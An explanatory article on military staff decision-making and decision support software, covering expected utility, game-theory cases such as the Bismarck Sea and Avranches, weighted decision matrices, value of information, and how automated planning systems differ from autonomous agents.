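# Decision support systems and decision theory in military command, compared with autonomous AI decision-making

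## Command decisions, decision support systems and autonomous agents

A decision support system is software that gives analyses, predictions or recommendations to a person who then decides. Armed forces use such systems to find enemy units, predict the effects of weapons and propose plans. An autonomous agent is software that selects actions and carries them out without a person approving each one. Decision theory, a field of philosophy, mathematics and economics, studies how to choose among options with uncertain outcomes. It applies to both kinds of software because it separates the parts of a choice that a machine can calculate from those a person must supply.

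### How a staff prepares a decision

NATO defines command as the authority of a member of the armed forces to direct, coordinate and control military forces. The commander decides what the force will try to achieve, with which units, in what order and at what risk. One person cannot work out all the alternatives for a large force, so staff officers do this and present the commander with options. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) sets out seven steps for this process. The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) has nearly the same seven steps, called the military decision-making process.

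Planning begins when a higher authority assigns a task or a commander anticipates one. The staff works out how much time is available and, by a rule of thumb in both manuals, uses no more than a third of it, leaving the rest for subordinate units to make their own plans. In mission analysis, the staff then determines what the force must achieve, what limits apply, and how the task fits into the superior's plan. The commander then issues planning guidance on what sort of plan the staff should look for.

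Next the staff develops courses of action, which are alternative plans for the commander to choose from. Each sets out which forces do what, where and in what order. NATO requires each one to be feasible with the time, space and resources available, complete, consistent with the mission, and different enough from the others to give the commander a real choice. It must also be acceptable, meaning that the likely gains justify the expected casualties, side effects, loss of forces and even media reaction. The staff therefore makes a value judgement before the commander chooses a plan. The staff revises or drops any plan that fails these tests, although the commander reviews the early candidates and can add or remove some.

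The staff then analyzes the surviving plans, mainly by wargaming, in which officers play out a plan move by move against colleagues who play the enemy. Ideally they test each plan against both the enemy's most likely course of action and the most dangerous one. According to NATO, a wargame brings out a plan's risks and opportunities but neither validates nor invalidates it. The staff then compares the plans by the commander's criteria and preferred method, such as free text, plus and minus signs, or numerical scores. It recommends the plan most likely to succeed among those with acceptable costs and a level of risk the commander is willing to take.

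The commander decides, drawing on the recommendation and on personal experience and judgement. NATO allows the commander to accept a plan, accept it with changes, merge two or more plans, or have the staff develop a new one. The commander should also explain their reasons, including which risks they have accepted. The staff then turns the decision into a detailed plan and orders.

Staffs do not always complete the full process. The U.S. Army wrote its staff handbook, *Military Decision-Making Process*, to reverse bad trends seen in training exercises. When time is very short, the Army's staff guide lets a commander order a single course of action, often an intuitive one, which the commander wargames mentally and hands over for refinement without comparing it to alternatives. The guide also acknowledges that the commander's decisions matter more than the process.

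### The river crossing

NATO's rule is to recommend the plan with the highest probability of success within limits. Two plans may be equally likely to succeed even though failure would be far worse under one of them. The rule doesn't account for this difference unless the worse failure would break one of the limits. Decision theory accounts for it by assigning every outcome a number for how good or bad it is.

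Suppose a commander must cross a river, either in the north or in the south. The enemy has a reserve force near one of the two sites, and the intelligence staff puts the probability that it is in the north at 0.6. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Reserve in the north (0.6) | Reserve in the south (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross north | 20 | 90 | 48 |
| Cross south | 70 | 40 | 58 |

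The four numbers in the middle are utilities, which measure how good each outcome is for the person making the decision rather than counting tanks or kilometers. One standard way to set them is to assign 100 to the best outcome of the whole operation and 0 to the worst, then ask the commander to compare certain outcomes with gambles. An outcome has a utility of 70 if the commander is indifferent between getting it for certain and taking a gamble with a 70 percent chance of the best outcome and a 30 percent chance of the worst. Utilities set this way already reflect the commander's attitude to risk, so analysts don't need to add it afterwards.

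The expected utility of an option is the average of its utilities, each weighted by the probability of its outcome:

- North: 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 90 = 12 + 36 = 48
- South: 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 40 = 42 + 16 = 58

So the commander should cross in the south. One reason to use this average rather than another rule is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It shows that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions (for instance, that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C) chooses as if maximizing expected utility. People often break these conditions, so the theorem doesn't necessarily describe how actual commanders choose.

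The better crossing depends on *p*, the probability that the reserve is in the north. Crossing north has an expected utility of 90 − 70*p*, and crossing south has 40 + 30*p*. The two are equal, at 55 each, when *p* is 0.5. North is better below that and south is better above it, so an intelligence officer who settles on 0.45 instead of 0.6 in effect moves the crossing from south to north.

Two commanders can also choose differently, without either making a mistake, because they assign different utilities. With the probability still at 0.6, a second commander who is in more of a hurry might rate a southern crossing that avoids the reserve at 50 instead of 70, because it still arrives rather late. South then has an expected utility of 46 and north still has 48, so the second commander crosses in the north.

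There is also reason to doubt the 0.6. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, separates predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about what people will do. Whether the far bank will bear the weight of a tank is a physical question, but where the enemy will have the reserve tomorrow is a question about people, for which accurate models and directly observed data are lacking. CSET thinks some of this uncertainty will never go away. An enemy who can guess the commander's reasoning may also place the reserve accordingly, and then the 0.6 is no longer fixed. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on one another, deals with that case.

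### What decision support systems produce

Software can fill in parts of the table. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) adopts an older definition of decision support systems as model-based procedures that process "data and judgements" to assist decision-makers. Because the inputs include judgements, a ranking on a screen may depend on somebody's earlier opinion of what matters.

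Typical outputs of decision support systems range from positions marked on a map to ranked lists of courses of action. A system may also pick out a vehicle in a satellite image, calculate what a weapon would do to a target, estimate how likely a scenario is, allocate scarce resources, or nominate targets. One of the better-known examples is the US military's Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors for analysis and targeting.

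*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision support systems back to the 1970s, when programmers relied on intricate decision trees. A rule-based system always gives the same output for the same input. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Developers now train many systems on large volumes of data instead of writing the rules by hand. Such a system can handle more varied inputs, but its users often cannot follow how it produced an output. Vendors also offer large language models, which are AI models trained on text to generate text, for writing briefings and drafting reports.

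Among decision support systems, planning software takes on the most of the staff's own work. Schubert, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations*, describe a method from the Swedish Defence Research Agency for supporting a mechanized battalion during a battle. The software generates thousands of alternative actions, evaluates them against the enemy's condition and movements, and offers revised courses of action as the fighting changes. "Autonomous" in the title refers to how the options are generated. A decision-maker still receives the results, so this is decision support by the definition above. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System for Military Operations* (2026) gives the usual reason for building such systems, which is that forces move too fast, see too far and carry weapons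 too advanced for people to plan comfortably on their own. The designers' premise is plausible, but it is not evidence that the resulting plans are better.

Nadibaidze and colleagues point out that calling the software "support" presumes that it benefits the human decision-maker, while in many cases it seems to reduce the human's role.

### Four stages of automation

Where does support end, then? Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work into four stages, each of which designers can automate to a different degree. Here they are at the river:

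| Stage | At the river | Decision support system | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Drones photograph vehicles near both sites | Software, people or both | Software, perhaps with reports from people |
| Analyzing it | The reserve is in the north with probability 0.6 | Largely software | Software |
| Selecting a decision | South, by 58 to 48 | Software may propose and rank; the commander chooses | Software chooses |
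| Carrying it out | Bridging units move south | People give the orders | Software sends the orders or steers the vehicles |

The border between decision support and autonomous decision-making is blurry and lies in how a decision is selected. A program that displays every possible crossing site leaves the commander a wide choice. Displaying only the best two narrows the choice, and if the program displays one site marked "recommended", the commander can do little more than agree or start again. Parasuraman and colleagues grade such differences on a ten-level scale that Sheridan and William Verplank had devised earlier. At level two the computer offers the full set of alternatives, at level four it suggests one, and at level ten it decides everything and ignores the human.

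Wood and colleagues use a different scheme to describe decision support, the loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that the American colonel John Boyd made popular. They reach much the same conclusion, that the software mostly serves observation and orientation and can also generate and rank options for the decision.

Autonomous agents include both weapons and other systems. Under the definition that Nadibaidze and colleagues use, autonomous weapon systems, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Software that reroutes supply trucks by itself is also an autonomous agent. An ordinary autopilot, by contrast, automates only carrying out a decision, since a pilot has chosen the destination.

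### In, on and out of the loop

Three terms describe how much control people have over a machine's individual actions. With a *human in the loop*, the machine acts only after a person approves the action. With a *human on the loop*, the machine acts unless a supervising person stops it. With a *human out of the loop*, no person can approve or stop the individual action.

Being "in" the loop differs in practice from being "on" it when the person does nothing. Suppose the software drafts an order sending the bridging units south while the commander is busy on the radio. The units stay where they are if the commander is in the loop, but leave when the time for a veto runs out if the commander is on the loop. These arrangements correspond to levels five and six of the ten-level scale, and a designer could switch between them by changing a single setting.

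Decision support always keeps a human in the loop, because a recommendation has no effect until somebody acts on it. An autonomous agent works with a human on the loop or out of it. Somebody still gave the agent its goal, switched it on and perhaps confined it to one stretch of river for six hours, but nobody decided on this particular crossing.

Commanders made some decisions in advance long before there were autonomous agents. NATO recommends a "decision support matrix", a table of conditions and responses that planners fill in beforehand. In its example, if a ground attack threatens the main supply base and the alternate base is ready and secure, the response is to recommend to the commander that the force move its supplies. An agent needs far more complete instructions in the form of a policy, which in decision theory is a rule that specifies what to do in every situation that may arise.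 It also needs its utilities beforehand. Wood and colleagues quote a standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which the right thing for an agent to do is "defined by the objective that we provide". They dislike the phrase because a toaster also does the right thing when it toasts bread, but it does show that an agent's values come from the people who provide its objective.

A commander who dislikes the answer in the river table can reconsider whether a southern crossing is really worth 70. An agent that has to act within seconds uses the 70 that somebody entered, perhaps months earlier and far from the river. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, 58 against 48. Both kinds of system require a decision about who supplies the probabilities and utilities, who makes the final choice, and when each of these happens.

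## The commander's estimate as a game against an enemy

Game theory replaces the fixed 0.6 of the river example with a second decision-maker, the enemy, who chooses where to put the reserve. In *Military Decision and Game Theory* (1954), Oliver Haywood argued that American staff officers already reasoned much like game theorists, but without the mathematics. Haywood, a US colonel, had begun work on the idea in 1950 as a student at the Air War College.

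Under earlier US doctrine, a commander chose the course of action with "the greatest promise of success in view of the enemy's capabilities". The staff paired each of its own plans with each action the enemy could take, judged how each pairing would turn out, and compared the results. Cantwell (2003), in *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making*, notes that the Army's later seven-step process kept this core and added only one step for receiving the mission and another for writing the orders.

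The staff can write its judgements in a table, with its own plans down the side and the enemy's along the top. A commander who takes every enemy capability seriously will judge each plan by the worst box in its row and pick the plan whose worst box is best. This rule is called maximin. Haywood noticed that John von Neumann's solution of a two-person zero-sum game starts from the same choice. Maximin is cautious because it guards against an enemy who finds out the plan and chooses the best reply.

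A game is zero-sum if whatever one side gains the other loses, as with the pot in a two-player poker game. One table of numbers can then represent both commanders' interests, since one wants a high number and the other a low one. War fits this definition only roughly. Cantwell cites the 1991 Gulf War, after which the allies claimed to have met all their objectives while the Iraqi government counted its own survival as a victory. He thinks the problem is smaller in a single battle, where one side's loss usually helps the other.

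### Two routes to Lae

Haywood's clearest case is the Battle of the Bismarck Sea. In early 1943 the Japanese command wanted to ship troops from Rabaul, on the island of New Britain, to Lae in New Guinea. The convoy could sail along the north coast of the island or the south coast, and either way the voyage took three days. The forecast was for bad weather in the north and clear skies in the south. General George Kenney, who commanded the Allied air forces in the area, had to concentrate his aircraft on one side or the other. Koudela, in *A gazdaságtudomány ajándéka a nemzetbiztonságnak*, a Hungarian study of Haywood's influence, reprints his table of the days of bombing that each combination would allow:

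| | Convoy sails north | Convoy sails south | Worst case for Kenney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft in the north | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Aircraft in the south | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Worst case for the Japanese | 2 | 3 | |

If both sides go north, the weather hides the ships for a day and Kenney gets two days of bombing. He also gets two if his aircraft are in the north and the convoy is in the south, because his crews find it easily but need a day to move over. If both sides go south, he gets all three days. His worst result is a single day of bombing, which happens when his aircraft are in the south and the ships are in the north, because both distance and cloud delay him.

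Kenney's maximin choice is north, which gives him at least two days. The Japanese want the number low, so they look for the column whose highest number is lowest. This rule, called minimax, is maximin applied from the opponent's side. It also selects north, where they suffer at most two days. Both choices lead to the same box, called a saddle point because neither side gains by changing alone. Kenney would drop from two days to one if he alone switched to the south, while the convoy would still suffer two if it alone switched. Learning the other side's plan therefore gives neither commander a reason to change his own, unless the other side is about to blunder.

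Kenney could not have found this answer by assuming the Japanese were equally likely to take either route. Bainbridge (2016), in *Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea*, points out that both rows add up to four days, so an American who looked only at his own totals would be indifferent. The Japanese side of the table settles the choice, because the northern route is never worse for them than the southern one and is sometimes better.

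Both sides did go north. Between March 2 and 4, 1943, Allied forces sank all eight transports and four of the eight escorting destroyers. Koudela still considers the Japanese decision well thought out, because a similar convoy had got through two months earlier and the Japanese did not know about a new Allied bombing technique. Japanese staff officers had wargamed the voyage and expected to lose four transports in ten. They took the right route but badly underestimated how much damage a day of bombing would do. Doubling or tripling the daily damage does not change the choice between north and south, but it matters a great deal to the decision whether to sail at all, and Haywood's table does not include the option of staying in Rabaul.

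### What the enemy can do and what he intends to do

At the beginning of August 1944, American forces were pouring out of Normandy through a narrow gap at Avranches, close to the sea. General Omar Bradley had troops he had not yet committed. He could send them back to reinforce the gap, send them east to harass or cut off a German withdrawal, or hold them where they were for a day and then decide. The German commander, Günther von Kluge, could attack the gap or withdraw. Nobody can count these outcomes in days of bombing, so Haywood only put them in order. In the table below, 6 is the best outcome for Bradley and 1 is the worst:

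| | Von Kluge attacks the gap | Von Kluge withdraws | Worst case for Bradley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforce the gap | Gap holds (2) | Weak pressure on the withdrawal (3) | 2 |
| Move east | Germans cut the gap (1) | Strong pressure (5) | 1 |
| Hold for a day | Gap holds, Germans encircled (6) | Moderate pressure (4) | 4 |
| Worst case for von Kluge | 6 | 5 | |

Bradley's maximin choice is to hold, which guarantees him at least 4. Von Kluge's is to withdraw, which limits Bradley to at most 5. This time the two guarantees differ. If Bradley were sure of a withdrawal, he would move east and get 5. But if von Kluge expected that, he would attack and cut the gap, and if Bradley expected the attack, he would hold. Knowing the enemy's intentions therefore matters a lot at Avranches, though it made almost no difference in the Bismarck Sea.

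According to Koudela, both generals made the rational choice. Hitler then overruled von Kluge and ordered him to attack. The attack began on August 7 and ended in disaster for the Germans, and von Kluge later killed himself.

Haywood used the case to contrast two ways of planning. A commander can plan for everything the enemy is able to do (its capabilities) or for what the enemy will probably do (its intentions). US doctrine favored planning on capabilities, which Haywood called conservative. He thought commanders could sometimes depart from this doctrine, and that game theory would let them work out how much they risked by doing so.

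In the river crossing example, a commander who plans on capabilities crosses in the south, where the worst outcome is 40, rather than in the north, where it is 20. If the intelligence officer lowers the probability of a northern reserve to 0.45, a commander who plans on intentions crosses in the north, where the expected utility is 58.5, compared with 53.5 in the south. Trusting the estimate therefore raises expected utility by 5 but lowers the worst outcome from 40 to 20. Whether that is worthwhile depends mostly on how far the commander trusts the intelligence officer.

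Haywood cited Pearl Harbor as an example of planners neglecting capabilities, because the US plan failed to allow for Japan's ability to bomb Hawaii. Cantwell agrees that capabilities should come first, because whatever the enemy intends must be among the things the enemy can do. But he concedes that a commander seldom has enough troops to cover everything the enemy could do and still mass a superior force anywhere. Caution can also do harm, and Thompson's *World War II Battles Reconsidered* blames excessive risk aversion for the rather disappointing Allied victory at Falaise later that August. NATO's wargames compromise by considering both the enemy's most likely course, which depends on intentions, and its most dangerous course, which depends on capabilities.

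### Choosing a crossing at random

Under maximin, the commander crosses the river in the south, which guarantees a utility of at least 40. If the enemy can choose where to put the reserve and wants to keep the commander's utility as low as possible, its safest choice is the north, which holds the commander to 70 at most. Because these two values differ, the game has no saddle point, and one side always has a reason to change its choice. If the commander plans to cross in the south, the enemy moves the reserve south. The commander then switches to the north, the enemy moves the reserve north, and the cycle repeats.

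Von Neumann's way out is a mixed strategy, which means choosing among the options at random with set probabilities, so that the enemy cannot predict the choice. Let *q* be the probability that the commander crosses in the north. The expected utility is then:

- Reserve in the north: 20*q* + 70(1 − *q*) = 70 − 50*q*
- Reserve in the south: 90*q* + 40(1 − *q*) = 40 + 50*q*

The two are equal, at 55, when *q* is 0.3. A commander who draws a random number from 1 to 10, and crosses in the north on a 1, 2 or 3, can expect 55 wherever the reserve is. Knowing that *q* is 0.3 does not help the enemy, so long as the draw itself stays secret. The enemy can also hold the commander to exactly 55 by placing the reserve at each site with probability one half. Von Neumann proved that in any two-person zero-sum game with a finite number of options, the best expected result one side can guarantee equals the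 lowest the other can hold it to, provided both can choose at random among their options.

A commander might not accept a random choice. The 55 is an average over possible outcomes, and the operation will have only one. If the reserve is in the north, the commander has a 30 percent chance of a 20, the worst outcome in the table, which crossing in the south would have ruled out. In theory this should not matter, because the utilities already allow for risk. But NATO also expects commanders to explain their decisions, and a random draw is a poor explanation for losing a bridging unit.

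Haywood wrote that mixed strategies present more difficulties than the rest of the theory but may be useful, particularly for small military organizations. Cantwell's discussion suggests that size matters because small units repeatedly make the same kind of decision, such as which road a supply convoy takes, while a major battle hardly ever recurs with the same mission, enemy, terrain and weather. He accepts this lack of repetition as a real difference between game theory and war.

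The objection is only half right, because the calculation of the 55 does not require more than one crossing. Repetition matters because it gives the enemy a pattern to learn. In a single battle, a commander whom the enemy cannot predict loses nothing by simply picking a site, since secrecy and deception keep the choice unpredictable, as a random draw would. The danger is that commanders may be easier to predict than they think. A commander who always plays safe crosses in the south, and an enemy who has read the same manual will expect the crossing there.

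### What Bradley knew

Ravid (1990), in *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence*, returned to Haywood's paper, by then one of the most cited in military operations research, and argued that facts revealed long after its publication bear on its central argument. The battle he means is almost certainly Avranches, and the facts concern Ultra, the intelligence the Allies got by decoding German radio messages, which was still secret when Haywood wrote. According to *ULTRA and the Allied Breakout in Normandy*, the signals released since then show that the Allied command knew of Hitler's plans for a counterattack almost as soon as the German commanders did. Military History Now's *Ultra and Overlord* (2019) adds that Ultra picked up the German forces gathering for the attack during the first week of August.

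Codebreaking also played a part in the Bismarck Sea, but it weakens Haywood's analysis less there. According to Bainbridge, the intercepts gave the Americans the convoy's starting point, destination and date but not its route, which is the subject of the table.

At Avranches, the decoded messages concerned the choice that Haywood supposed Bradley had to guess. If Bradley knew the attack was coming, he had to consider only the left-hand column of the table. Holding for a day is the best option in that column, and it is also the maximin choice. His order is therefore consistent both with following doctrine without knowing the enemy's plan and with knowing about the attack in advance, so it is not evidence that commanders reason as Haywood described. Historians dispute how much he knew and how early. Some write that Ultra revealed the timing of the attack, while others call the story of the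 forewarned defenders a myth. The logic of the table is valid either way, and Avranches remains a good classroom example of a game without a saddle point.

### Where the numbers come from

Most military outcomes are harder to count than days of bombing. Cantwell, a lieutenant colonel in the US Army, observed that half a century after Haywood the Army still had no doctrinal method for putting values in the boxes. He proposed a ten-step method and tried it on the Tannenberg campaign of August 1914, in which a German army faced two larger Russian armies, one to the north and one to the south. He gave the Germans four courses of action and the Russians six, which makes 24 combinations.

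In the first four steps, the staff picks the friendly plan with the best chance of a decisive victory, ranks all the friendly plans by their best possible effects, ranks the enemy's replies to each plan, and marks every combination as a win, a tie or a loss. The staff then numbers the combinations, counting down through the wins from 24 for the best case, counting up through the losses from 1 for the worst, and giving the ties the numbers left in the middle. In the tenth step, the staff just copies everything into an ordinary table.

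Cantwell then looked for dominated options, meaning those that do worse than some other option whatever the opponent does. He could strike out two German plans and three Russian ones, which left this:

| | Russians attack in the north | Russians attack in the south | Russians defend in depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germans attack in the north | 3 (loss) | 15 (tie) | 2 (loss) |
| Germans defend along the Vistula | 10 (loss) | 9 (loss) | 18 (win) |

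The German maximin is 9 and the Russian minimax is 10, so there is no saddle point. Cantwell used a free computer program to find the Germans' best mixed strategy, which is to defend along the river Vistula with probability 92.3 percent and attack in the north with probability 7.7 percent. Its value is 9.46, barely better than the 9 the Germans can guarantee by always defending. Cantwell took the small probability of attack to mean that the Germans should make the Russians fear one, which is a sensible way to turn a mixed strategy into a plan a general would use.

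The method only partly solves the problem he set himself. Ranks are enough to find dominated options, maximin choices and saddle points, which depend only on the order of the outcomes. The 7.7 percent also depends on how much better one outcome is than another, which the ten steps don't measure. Suppose the staff keeps all 24 outcomes in the same order but decides that the one ranked 10 is nearly as good as the tie ranked 15, and so values it at 14, with the outcomes ranked 11 to 14 squeezed between 14 and 15. The Germans should then attack in the north with a probability of 29 percent. Proper utilities would remove this arbitrariness, but the commander would have to compare 22 separate outcomes with gambles to get them.

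Other signs suggest that the numbers mean less than they seem to. The value of 9.46 lies between two outcomes that Cantwell had marked as German losses, and he warns that a commander can't tell from the figure alone who wins. He also left politics out of the values, although he says that political pressure made a withdrawal to the Vistula extremely undesirable for the Germans. The Germans actually attacked in the south, where they destroyed a Russian army. A staff using the ten steps in 1914 would have eliminated that plan before the commander had to choose, because Cantwell's table ranks defending along the Vistula higher against all six Russian courses of action. This doesn't prove the ranking wrong. Some historians think the plan worked only because the Russians in the north failed to press their advantage, and maximin is designed to ignore the chance of such a mistake.

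The procedure does require officers to consider every pairing, including those in which their favorite plan does badly, and to leave a record of what they believed. This discipline is useful even if nobody ever uses it to compute a probability.

Lunde (2020), in *The Use of Game Theory at the Operational Level*, reports that staffs planning campaigns still tend not to use game theory. He puts this down to the complexity of the situations, the way each side keeps reacting to the other, and mathematics that most Army staff officers haven't learned. He recommends sticking to simple games.

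Software offers another remedy because computers can handle far larger games. McCarthy, Dahan and White (2024), in *Dynamic Operational Planning in Warfare*, extend Haywood's single battle to a whole campaign. At each stage, every commander on either side may attack or reinforce one objective, such as an airport or control of the air, and the result changes which battles are possible next. If an attack has a 0.6 chance of success and reinforcements would stop it half the time, reinforcing the objective lowers that chance to 0.3. The program works out the best mixed strategy for both sides in every possible situation, so its output is a policy in the sense of decision theory. McCarthy and colleagues tested it on a fictional war, and they leave it to wargamers, operational planners and weapons experts to supply the probabilities.

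## How planning software scores courses of action

An expected-utility calculation needs a list of options, the events that could affect them, a probability for each event, a prediction of how each option turns out, and a value for each outcome. Ranking the options is then simple arithmetic. Planning software concentrates mostly on listing options and predicting outcomes. It treats values more loosely and often replaces them with something easier to compute, such as the probability of success.

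### From an order to a recommended plan

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes a South Korean design for a planning system in enough detail to compare it with the river table. The design is not a working product, and the paper notes that secrecy makes it hard to judge how mature the real systems are.

In their design, a language model reads the order from higher headquarters and picks out the unit's tasks and purpose. Other models draw a map of the enemy. They start with a template based on the enemy's doctrine, which might put command posts on high ground along the main line of attack and artillery behind hills. They fit the template to the actual terrain, add the units observers have found, and estimate where the rest are. The map shows observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines. The software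 then uses the map to draw up several possible enemy plans and estimates how likely and how threatening each one is.

The software then generates plans for the friendly side. In the paper's simplified example, a battalion must take a hill and a road from an enemy with two companies and a platoon in front and a weakened company behind. Park and colleagues believe that current AI can generate every feasible plan if it has data on routes, enemy positions and friendly units. Whether it can depends on what counts as a separate plan, since leaving ten minutes later is also an alternative.

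Finally, the software plays each plan against the most likely enemy plan and compares the plans by probability of success, expected damage and reliability. The commander sees these results with an explanation, but the full architecture selects the plan with the highest probability of success.

So the design estimates probabilities for several enemy plans but simulates only the likeliest. This can change which site it recommends in the river example. The hurried second commander rates a southern crossing that avoids the reserve at only 50, but that still beats the 20 for a northern crossing if the reserve is in the north, which is the likeliest case. Weighting both reserve positions by their probabilities, however, puts the northern crossing ahead by 48 to 46. The software would recommend the southern crossing, the worse site, because it ignores the 40 percent chance that the reserve is in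 the south.

Choosing the plan most likely to succeed is a special case of maximizing expected utility, in which every success is worth 100 and every failure 0. That may be about right for seizing a bridge before the enemy blows it up, but in most operations some successes are much better than others. The rule would rank a plan with an 80 percent chance of success that loses half the battalion above one with a 78 percent chance that loses a tenth of it. The design displays the damage, so a commander can object, but it doesn't specify how much damage to accept for an extra percentage point of success.

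### The weighted decision matrix

Staffs that want to count several things at once use a decision matrix, with or without software. Marine Corps University's *6-15 Comparison Matrix* presents it as a fairly simple way to give the commander the relative merits of each plan. The staff scores every plan on each criterion, multiplies the scores by weights, and adds them up. Here a higher score is better:

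| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 3 | 1 |
| Protection | 1 | 2 |
| Total with equal weights | 4 | 3 |
| Total when protection counts triple | 6 | 7 |

Plan A wins at equal weights, and plan B wins when protection counts three times as much as speed. If *w* is the weight on protection and speed has a weight of 1, A scores 3 + *w* and B scores 1 + 2*w*, so they tie when *w* is 2. The choice therefore depends on whether a point of protection is worth more than two points of speed. A commander can answer that question more easily than interpret a score of 7 to 6.

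Adding weighted scores is valid only under fairly strict conditions. On each criterion, a step from 1 to 2 must be worth as much as a step from 2 to 3. The weights must also fit the scales, so if the staff starts scoring protection from 10 to 20 instead of from 1 to 2, a weight of 3 chosen for the old scale has to change. To set that weight, the staff therefore has to ask how much speed the commander would give up to go from the worst protection among the courses of action to the best, not just how important protection is.

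The value of one criterion also must not depend on the level of another. Speed and protection do not meet this condition if a fast column crosses before the enemy can fire, because protection then matters only for a slow column.

Weighted scoring must meet a further condition when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose that in one gamble, a coin toss decides between a crossing that is fast and protected (3 for speed and 2 for protection) and one that is slow and exposed (1 and 1). In a second gamble, the toss decides between a crossing that is fast but exposed (3 and 1) and one that is slow but protected (1 and 2). Both gambles average 3.5 with equal weights, and they tie under any other weights. A commander who especially wants to avoid being both slow and exposed will prefer the second gamble, and no choice of weights can represent that preference.

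The matrix has no column for probabilities either. If plan A is fast only when the road is dry, the officer who scored it 3 had to factor in the chance of rain, and nobody else can tell from the score how that was done.

### When the scores are only ranks

Schropfer (2016), an Army captain writing in the Army Chemical Review, discusses matrices that use ranks instead of scores. The best plan on each criterion gets a 1, the next gets a 2, and the lowest total wins. Plans A and B tie at 3 each when ranked this way, although A led by 4 to 3 on the original scores. The ranks don't show that A leads by two points on speed while B leads by only one on protection. If protection is weighted by 1.5, A still wins on scores, by 4.5 to 4, but B wins on ranks because its total is 3.5 and A's is 4.

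Weighting ranks can also let one criterion decide the result. In one of Schropfer's examples, plan A is better on the most important of four criteria and plan B is better on the other three. The weights are 6, 3, 2 and 1, and the lower total wins. Both plans total 18, and the staff breaks the tie in favor of A because it is better on the most important criterion. If the top weight were 5 instead of 6, B would win, 16 to 17. So once one weight is as large as all the others together, that criterion decides between two plans. A commander may want that, but then the staff doesn't need to fill in the other rows. Schropfer warns that this happens most often with three criteria or fewer. With three equally weighted criteria, doubling any one weight is enough.

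*Risk-Decision Methodology* (Brender, 2025) comes close to making this mistake. Brender, a retired Army major who has taught the planning process, recommends comparing plans on two to four major risks, preferably three, and gives "twice or three times as important" as an example of weighting. But he also suggests using measured amounts, which avoids the problem. If artillery can suppress enemy air defenses for 60 minutes and a deception plan can distract them for 30, the staff can report the minutes instead of ranking the two options first and second.

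Minutes are a better measure than ranks, but they don't measure utility. If the aircraft need 25 minutes, the second half hour adds little more than a safety margin, but if they need 45, the deception plan may be close to worthless. Brender also tells planners to leave out things they can't measure, such as public sentiment, and always to weight risks to the mission above risks to the force. He lets planners choose the size of the weights, so in effect a staff officer decides how many casualties a better chance of success is worth, a value judgement the commander might want to make.

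When plans are ranked, adding one that nobody intends to choose can also change which plan wins. Brender complains that staffs often prepare the plan the commander already favors along with two "throwaways". Suppose A is faster, B is better protected, and they tie on ranks, where the lower total wins. If the staff adds a plan C that is worse than A on both criteria but faster than B, B drops to third on speed and A wins by 3 to 4. If C is instead worse than B on both but better protected than A, B wins by 3 to 4. An officer could therefore tip the decision by picking a suitable throwaway. Totals of real scores avoid this problem because adding C leaves the scores of A and B unchanged.

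In April 2016 the U.S. Army issued a change to *FM 6-0 Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), partly to correct errors in how the manual weighted criteria. Software can add up a decision matrix without arithmetic mistakes, but that won't fix a badly constructed matrix. The review *Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making* suggests that when several options score about the same, the software should show them all and leave the choice to the user.

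### What it is worth to find the reserve

A staff that doubts its numbers can try to find out more before the commander decides. The value of information is how much expected utility rises as a result. Without further information, the best choice at the river is the southern crossing, worth 58. If the commander could learn for certain where the reserve is, they would cross in the south when it is in the north, for 70, and in the north when it is in the south, for 90:

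0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 90 = 42 + 36 = 78

Knowing where the reserve is raises expected utility from 58 to 78, so the information is worth 20, and no reconnaissance of the reserve can be worth more.

Real reconnaissance makes mistakes. Suppose a drone reports the correct site 80 percent of the time, wherever the reserve is, and the commander crosses at the other site. The expected utility is then:

- Reserve in the north: 0.6 × (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20) = 36
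- Reserve in the south: 0.4 × (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40) = 32

The total is 68, so this drone is worth 10. A drone that is right only 60 percent of the time is worth nothing, because information has value only if it could improve the decision. When this drone reports the reserve in the north, the commander crosses in the south as already planned. When it reports the reserve in the south, the probability of a northern reserve falls to 0.5, where the two crossings are equally good.

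It also takes time. Suppose waiting for the drone lets the enemy dig in, which lowers every utility in the table by 15. Acting now has an expected utility of 58, so the commander should still wait for perfect information, which yields 63, but not for the 80 percent drone, which yields 53.

Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, mention a rule of thumb for this trade-off that General Colin Powell made famous. Under this rule, a commander needs at least 40 percent of the information before deciding but should not wait for more than 70 percent, because the decision may then come too late. The drone example shows that the right stopping point depends on what is at stake and what the missing information could change.

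### Deep Green and its successors

Programmers have built very different amounts of this calculation into planning software:

| Method | What it looks for | Probabilities | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | An option that passes every rule | Usually none | Inside the rules |
| Deep Green | Futures that are likely, valuable and flexible | Explicit | Explicit ratings |
| The design by Park and colleagues | The plan most likely to succeed | Explicit | Success or failure, with damage as a separate figure |
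| A language model on its own | A fitting answer in text | In words, if at all | Not separate from the answer |

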